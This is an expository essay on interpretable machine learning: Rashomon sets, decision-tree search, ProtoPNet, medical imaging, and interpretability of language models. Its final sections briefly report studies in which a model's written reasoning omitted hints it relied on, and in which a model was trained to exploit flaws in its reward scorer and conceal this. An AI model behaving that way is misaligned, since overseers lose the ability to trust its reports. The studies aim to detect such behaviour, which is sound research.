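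When several very different algorithms perform about equally well on new data, the set of accurate models is probably large, so a slow search for a readable one is more likely to succeed. Running a few standard algorithms first is a quick way to check.

Even then, "simpler" in these theorems means a smaller class of models, and the models in a smaller class aren't necessarily easier to understand. For example, a class of ten fixed neural networks is very small, but nobody could follow how any of them works.

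### Why noise favours simpler models

Data about people are noisy, meaning two people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, one released prisoner may find a job while another with the same record doesn't. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that this randomness leads analysts to simpler models.

Noise first raises the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong in a share p of cases, its loss has variance p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for a 10% error rate. If a random 20% of the labels flip, the same model's measured error rises to 26% and the variance to 0.19. Training error then becomes a worse guide to error on new cases. The researchers' bound on the gap between the two includes a term proportional to the square root of the variance divided by the number of cases, and in this example that term grows by 46%.

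An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the difference and switch to a smaller class, such as shallower trees. The smaller class usually has a larger Rashomon ratio, because each extra level of a tree adds bad trees faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern on 19 datasets. By the argument about balls, the analyst may then find an even simpler model that does as well. In a separate test on 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels, and the number of good trees in the same class rose on average.

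They prove that noise raises the ratio for one kind of linear regression, but say the general link rests mostly on experiments. Noise also may not lead to a readable model, because analysts stop simplifying when overfitting stops, which may be long before anyone can read the result. As noise increased, cross-validation chose fewer boosted trees, but a model with 50 trees instead of 200 is still a black box. The variance term also shrinks as data accumulate, falling to a tenth with a hundred times as many cases, so noise gives less reason to simplify a model trained on millions of records.

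The argument does not extend to most images and language. Rudin points out that if a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. Very complex networks dominate problems with so little noise, but she says they have made no progress on many noisy ones "because they can't". Low noise doesn't always make the set of accurate models small, though. Nearly every method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are easy to tell apart.

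The distinction also helps explain why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. A finished model's outputs contain no noise, so a simple model that imitates it has to reproduce all its complications. A simple model trained on the original outcomes only has to predict those outcomes as well as the black box does.

### Finding every good tree

In 2022, Rudin's group released TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to find every good decision tree for a dataset, meaning every tree within a set tolerance of the best one. GOSDT keeps only the partial trees that might beat the best tree found so far, but TreeFARMS has to keep all those that might come within the tolerance, and it often runs out of memory.

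PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, saves work by estimating how good a tree each possible first question can lead to. It uses a modified LicketySPLIT to build a good tree quickly on each side of the question. If the two trees' scores add up to more than the cut-off, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise it searches both sides in the same way, and the limit for each side is the cut-off minus the other side's score. With a cut-off of 0.3605 and a right-hand tree that scores 0.15, trees on the left can score up to 0.2105. If PRAXIS later finds a right-hand tree that scores 0.14, it raises the left-hand limit to 0.2205 and searches again.

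These are the time and memory each algorithm needed for trees up to five questions deep, with λ at 0.02 and a 3% tolerance:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no variables | TreeFARMS | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds, 3.7 GB | 0.09 seconds, 0.13 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 seconds, 28.3 GB | 0.79 seconds, 0.29 GB |
| Churn (customers who leave) | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 35 seconds, 0.28 GB |

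SORTeD, a rival that also finds the exact set, took 34 hours and 22 GB on the churn data.

The quick trees are sometimes worse than the best possible ones, so PRAXIS can drop a question that belongs in a good tree, but it rarely does. On 22 datasets where the researchers knew the full set of good trees, PRAXIS found all of them on 20 at these settings, and over 99% on the other two. With a smaller size penalty, its lowest average recall was 98.4%. Nobody can check its recall on the largest problems. On a physics dataset with 11 million cases, PRAXIS took 40 minutes and no other method finished.

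### Choosing among good models

A list of good models lets experts act on objections they hadn't thought of in advance. Con Edison's engineers, for example, recognised the problem with neutral cables only when they saw a model that used them. With the whole list, an analyst can filter out the models that use a suspect variable, or pick the one that treats two groups most equally, without starting a new search. A program called TimberTrek lets people browse the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data.

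A variable's importance can differ among the good models in the set. A common test scrambles one variable and measures how much worse the model gets. In the FICO data, scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit people were using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but made no difference to the most accurate readable model. The lab's Rashomon Importance Distribution repeats the test on all the good models, over many resampled versions of the data, and reports the range of results. In a dispute like the one over COMPAS and race, that range would show how much good models of the Florida data depend on race, but not what COMPAS itself uses.

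Models that are about equally accurate can still disagree about individual people. Two models that each misclassify 30% of defendants could disagree about as many as 60% of them. Semenova and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average disagreement between good models. If the best model has a 33% error rate, like the trees for Broward County, and a good model is one whose error is within 1 percentage point of that, the limit is about 47%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but some defendants will be high risk under one model and low risk under another that is just as accurate. If the court uses a readable model, these defendants can see exactly which rule applied to them, but not why the court chose that model over the other.

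Rudin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest computing the highest and lowest predictions that any good model would give for a person. A court could treat a wide range as a reason not to rely on the score. Black boxes have the same problem, but it is harder to see, since changing only the random numbers used in training can alter their behaviour. Finding the Rashomon set makes the arbitrariness measurable, but someone still has to justify the choice of model.

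Publishing the whole set also creates a privacy risk. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that varied sets help an institution recover from manipulation. If people learn to manipulate one tree's predictions, the institution can switch to an equally good tree that makes different mistakes. But an attack reconstructed the training data more accurately as the researchers released more trees, up to 200, and it worked best when the trees differed most. In medicine or criminal justice, those data could be private records.

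### How large the accuracy gap is

FICO's data are a favourable case for Rudin, and black boxes have improved since she first made her claim. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, they predict the rest without further training. This weakens the argument from noise, which concerns an analyst who has to learn everything from one dataset, because pretraining already gives the network information about which patterns are plausible.

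*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) tested eight such networks on 171 datasets. One of them, TabFM, beat carefully tuned boosted trees even with half its layers replaced by a simple linear step. The result that best fits Rudin's theory is that cutting networks down to a single layer caused the largest average loss on an artificial dataset whose labels follow a logical rule and contain no randomness. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a Rashomon effect among the networks themselves, with three of them reaching similar accuracy by different methods.

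Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built the main public ranking, *TabArena*, from 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053. It includes explainable boosting machines, which are generalized additive models that learn their curves by boosting. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. The technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives its model a rating of 1866, which implies that it beats the untuned forest about 99% of the time. Progress is rapid. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a rating of 1676 for their own new foundation model, which placed only 11th out of 99.

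Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. A model that was better by a tenth of a percentage point on every dataset would win every time. Rudin allows that interpretable models may be slightly less accurate, so the size of the gap matters. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) provides a more direct comparison on seven datasets. The table shows macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight, for XGBoost (a popular boosted-tree program) and for the better of logistic regression and a decision tree.

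| Dataset | XGBoost | Best simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a hand gesture | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

The gaps are smallest for the customer and credit data, as Rudin would expect, because those outcomes depend partly on later events. The gesture data fit her account less well. XGBoost is far from perfect there, which might suggest noise, but the simple models are much worse. So low accuracy from a black box is not enough to show that a simple model will match it.

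The type of simple model also matters. On the customer data, the decision tree beat logistic regression by 0.134, nine times the gap between the tree and XGBoost. Elhadri and colleagues did not test additive models, which might have closed some of the gaps, or foundation models, which might have widened them. Rudin's claim looks sound for the kind of credit and recidivism data her group has tested, but it is too strong as a general statement about tabular data.

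### A rule for regulators

In *Stop Explaining*, Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model with the same performance exists. She also offered a weaker rule requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

In her written statement for the Senate's AI forum, Rudin proposed a stronger rule, which would prohibit black boxes in decisions that deeply affect someone's life "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed". The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, with exceptions for models that are 100% accurate or whose results people can easily check. She also called for the government to certify anyone with access to biometric data used to build AI, and opposed facial recognition for mass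 surveillance. She expected generative AI to be hard to detect because people can easily remove watermarks, so she wanted phone companies, social media firms and others that provide information at scale to disclose where it came from.

The statement doesn't specify whether critics must prove that an equally accurate interpretable model exists or the company must prove that none does. Critics would need only one example, but to find it they would need the data, which the company may keep secret. The company has the data but can't prove that no such model exists. A proof from CORELS that a rule list is optimal doesn't cover scoring systems or additive models, and without a fixed definition of interpretability there is no complete list of models to rule out.

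A regulator could instead require evidence of a serious search for an interpretable model. The weaker rule comes close to this, but a company that wants to keep its black box has a reason to search badly. It could run CART, report a poor result and stop. Rudin and colleagues say that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, so the regulator would have to specify newer methods or let outsiders try.

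Independent testing would help. The US standards agency NIST already tests facial recognition algorithms, and Rudin wants it to test other kinds of algorithm too. She cites software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixed DNA samples. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, serious doubts arose about its accuracy, and the city eventually stopped using it. A tester with access to a lender's data could run the interpretable methods itself, without the lender having to publish its customers' records.

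The regulator would also have to decide what "equally accurate" means. In the FICO data, the seven-leaf tree was almost 2 percentage points less accurate than the best model. A lender with 100,000 applicants could describe that as nearly 2,000 extra mistakes, while a regulator could point out that the difference was within the variation between test samples. If the rule allowed no tolerance, a company could keep its black box by beating every interpretable model by a tenth of a point.

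## Interpretable neural networks, language models and mechanistic interpretability

Rules and point scores suit tabular data, where every variable means something. A single pixel or voltage reading has no meaning by itself, so a model for photographs or brain recordings first has to build its own variables. Neural networks do this by passing the raw numbers through many layers of arithmetic, but nobody decides what the intermediate layers represent. Rudin's lab keeps most of the network and restricts its final steps so that people can follow them.

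### Classifying birds by their parts

The lab's best-known design is ProtoPNet, a prototype network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one region of the photograph.
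2. The network stores 10 prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, which are vectors of the same length. For each prototype, it finds the cell whose vector is closest.
3. It converts the squared distance d between the two into a similarity score, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

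Training first pulls the vectors of each species towards that species' prototypes and away from other species' prototypes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training photograph of the same species, so users can see the patch it came from. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype woodpecker head and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing. These scores are used directly in computing the total, whereas a saliency map is not used to make the prediction it is meant to explain.

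Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each with the unmodified version:

| Base network | Unmodified | ProtoPNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

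The prototypes raised accuracy for the two oldest networks and lowered it for the other four. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but that result compares three networks with one, and the user has up to 6,000 prototypes to consider.

Rudin worked on explaining models by example before ProtoPNet. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorts data into groups and represents each group by one real member and the features that define it. For a group of chili recipes, the method picked one recipe and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients. In an experiment, 24 people assigned recipes to groups from their ingredients alone. They were right 85.9% of the time when they saw an example recipe for each group, and 71.3% when they saw a list of top ingredients from a standard method.

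Matching, a way to estimate a treatment's effect, relies on similar comparisons. It compares treated patients with untreated ones who resemble them in relevant ways, and a doctor can inspect the matches and object to a bad one. FLAME, a matching algorithm from Rudin and colleagues, first matches people who have the same value for every variable. It then drops the variable that is least useful for predicting the outcome and tries to match the people who remain.

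### Whether the similarity is one people can see

A prototype explains a prediction only if a person would agree with the network that the two patches look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a network can match patches that look different to people and miss matches that people would see.

They first took photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly and tried to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird, such as a head prototype matching the stomach. They changed pixels by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. This worked for at least one of a photograph's five closest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one version of the network and 93% with another. Training the networks to resist such changes cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered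 photographs by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment is more worrying because the problem it found can arise without an attack. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from several sources. The trained networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% of the originals. They had learned to use compression to identify species, but their explanations still pointed to parts of birds. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the word "portable" on chest X-rays, and the interpretable design didn't expose it. Compressing training photographs at random largely fixed the problem, but an analyst would have to suspect compression before trying this.

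*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested prototype explanations on people, with 50 online participants in each study. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches looked were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's scores. They believed 73% of its correct predictions, but also 54% of its wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, a common saliency map, they believed 72% of correct predictions and 67% of wrong ones, so prototypes caused less misplaced trust. But when participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four, they did better with Grad-CAM (71%) than with ProtoPNet (55%).

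The HIVE participants were not bird experts, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the studies for hiding the similarity scores and separating the prototypes by species, which is not how the network uses them. The HIVE participants said they would give up explanations only for a model that was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk ones, which fits Rudin's focus on high stakes.

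Later work tries to make the prototypes clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) measures how much properties such as colour and texture matter to each prototype. Rudin's group proposed showing several patches for each prototype instead of one. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) finds that the prototypes of earlier networks often repeated each other, and obtains more varied ones by clustering the features of large pretrained image models. Nauta's method adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed not to need one, which suggests that ProtoPNet makes its final addition readable but not the similarity scores it adds up.

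### Giving the internal axes names

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to make the internal numbers themselves meaningful. The output of a layer is a point in a space with many axes, and ordinary training gives no axis a meaning. Concept whitening replaces one layer of the network with the operation

new point = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Here z is the original point and μ is the average over the data. W rescales the points so that the axes are uncorrelated and have equal spread. Q is a rotation, which preserves both properties. Training alternates between the main task and adjusting Q so that pictures of beds, for example, score highly on one axis and pictures of people on another. These pictures can come from a separate labelled collection.

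After one extra pass through a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, four standard networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy. The researchers also compared pictures by the angles between the points representing them. In an ordinary network, pictures of different concepts were 0.94 times as similar as pictures of the same concept, so the concepts were hardly separated. Whitening cut the ratio to 0.35.

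The method also shows how concepts develop from layer to layer. When the researchers whitened an early layer, the pictures that scored highest on its "airplane" axis had white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, whether or not the objects were airplanes. Chen and colleagues say that the method gives some insight into what a network is doing, but not a full understanding of its computation.

### Mammograms

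Bird photographs are a test case for Rudin's argument, which concerns decisions such as whether to biopsy a breast lump. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied ProtoPNet to mammograms. Their first attempt scored well but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. They corrected this by having a radiologist mark the important details on 30 images and penalising the network in training when its prototypes responded elsewhere.

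IAIA-BL first scores the edge of a lump as spiky, blurred or clearly defined, then predicts cancer from those three scores alone. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the type of edge, IAIA-BL had an AUROC of 0.951 and an ordinary network 0.947. For cancer, IAIA-BL had 0.84, the ordinary network 0.87 and Duke's radiologists 0.91. The cancer test had only 75 images, so the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

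About 94% of the pixels that the interpretable network's prototypes responded to most strongly were inside the lesion, compared with 45% to 53% for saliency maps of the ordinary network. But the researchers had excluded 620 of their 1,136 images, which showed lumps with partly hidden edges or small lobes. They also note that radiologists recommend a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 2%, so an estimated risk of 5% leads to the same decision as one of 95%. They left to future work the question of whether the system helps radiologists.

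Mirai, a leading black box model, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. In a later project, *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) kept the first part of Mirai and replaced the rest with a simple comparison of tissue in the left and right breasts. They tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 5-year breast cancer risk from mammogram data*. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai's AUROC was 0.79 and Mirai's was 0.84. For cancer within five years, the scores were 0.66 and 0.71. Both differences were statistically significant. AsymMirai's three-year AUROC was 0.92 in 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue over time, but this was a small and unusual subgroup.

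Rudin regards the asymmetry as a new imaging marker, which would be a benefit of an interpretable model. Donnelly and colleagues also concluded that asymmetry was a key to Mirai's reasoning, but that is harder to accept on Rudin's principles. The two models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.7, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Rudin has warned against inferring how a black box works from similar outputs, using the example of a model that imitates a race-blind score by using race. The two models share their first part, which makes the inference more plausible here, but it doesn't show that the part of Mirai that Donnelly's team removed was comparing the two breasts. Under Rudin's proposed rule, a hospital could keep using Mirai, since AsymMirai is less accurate.

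### Brain recordings, and whether readers improved

The 2HELPS2B seizure score starts from patterns that an expert has already found in an EEG. Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype network to find such patterns in the recording itself (*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, 2022). They used 50,697 samples from 2,711 intensive-care patients, which 124 raters sorted into seizures, four other harmful patterns and everything else. Two raters agreed on only 52% of samples on average, so the network includes prototypes for recordings that fall between two classes. It beat the best black box by a statistically significant margin, with an average AUROC of 0.91 on data from the original hospital and 0.85 at a second one.

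The researchers also tested whether the network helped people classify samples. They invited 13 medical workers, and eight completed the study. The participants included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. They classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the network's help, in random order. Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and all eight improved.

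This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped. Participants saw both a similar recording from the network's memory and a bar chart of its predictions. They could have improved by following the chart, which a black box could also have supplied, and the study had no group that got help from a black box. The researchers had also chosen samples on which experts largely agreed. They acknowledge that a doctor still has to guess how the network weighed features such as the height and spacing of the waves when it judged two recordings similar.

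### Language models

Unlike a prototype network, which chooses from a fixed list of classes, a language model can write anything. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity, and why we don't need black boxes* (August 2026), Rudin said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. She called this problem an important research direction. She accepts black boxes whose output a person can check and correct, such as software that outlines organs on a scan.

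Medical diagnosis is a harder case. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system MAI-DxO, which questions simulated patients and orders tests, was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Rudin wrote her proposed rule before MAI-DxO existed, but its wording suggests that it would allow such a system if no interpretable model could match it. There is no obvious candidate, since scoring systems can't interview a patient and her argument about noise doesn't extend to free text. Her question about whether a model applies to the patient at hand is still relevant, because simulated patients answer from case files.

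Language models can also write out their reasoning, but that doesn't make them interpretable in Rudin's sense. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

A hospital could instead use a language model to turn a patient's notes into named variables and a scoring system to make the prediction from them. Like AsymMirai, this would follow a black box with a readable final step, but here a doctor could check the variables against the notes.

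### Reading a network after training

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, component by component, how a trained network computes its outputs. Rudin didn't discuss it in the AIhub interview. Her closest published argument is in the concept whitening paper, where she and her coauthors warned that methods that search a trained network for concepts assume an orderly internal layout that training does not ensure. Mechanistic interpretability researchers largely agree that this order is missing. They think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and they train a second network to separate the activity into "features" that each have one meaning.

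Rudin and mechanistic researchers disagree mainly about when to work on interpretability. Rudin builds it in as a constraint before or during training. Mechanistic researchers work on finished models, so they can study systems people already use without making those systems less capable.

They also test faithfulness differently. ProtoPNet's explanation is faithful by construction, because the scores it displays are the ones it adds up to make its prediction. Mechanistic researchers change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as their account predicts. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". ProtoPNet's critics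 ran a similar test by altering photographs, and the explanations moved, which suggests that faithfulness by construction isn't enough.

The two approaches also serve different people. Rudin wants a judge or doctor to understand a particular prediction. Mechanistic researchers mostly want developers to understand what a model is capable of and whether it has goals that its training concealed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Three teams that could inspect the model and its training data discovered the objective, and a fourth that could only talk to it did not. Some of the successful teams' evidence came from searching the training data, so interpretability only partly explains their success.

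Rudin's 2019 objection to unfaithful explanations applies only partly to this research. She pointed out that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. That point has less force when researchers test an explanation by intervening on the original network, because an account of the wrong mechanism should fail. Her point that explanations are incomplete has more force here. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's readable replacement for a small language model chose the same next word-piece as the original only about half the time. The researchers can make the two match on a given prompt by adding correction terms, but those terms are unexplained. They said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

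The Dallas example shows that a partial account can still be correct about the part it covers. But a partial account is much less useful for ruling out a dangerous mechanism, which could be in the unexplained part.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, which people can't understand by tracing every part. They therefore doubt that more effort will help, and would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons. Their argument supports Rudin's pessimism about explaining black boxes in detail, but not her remedy of building interpretable models from the start, since their alternative also begins with a network that is already trained.

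Some developers now build readable structure into language models from the start. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes small models in which training forced most connection weights to zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar quality, but the sparse models needed far more computing power. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that splits its internal activity into concepts named by people, concepts it learned itself, and a remainder. A user can see how much each concept contributed to each piece of text. This design is much closer to Rudin's approach than mechanistic interpretability is, but the remainder is unlabelled, and a concept's name may not accurately describe what it represents in the model.
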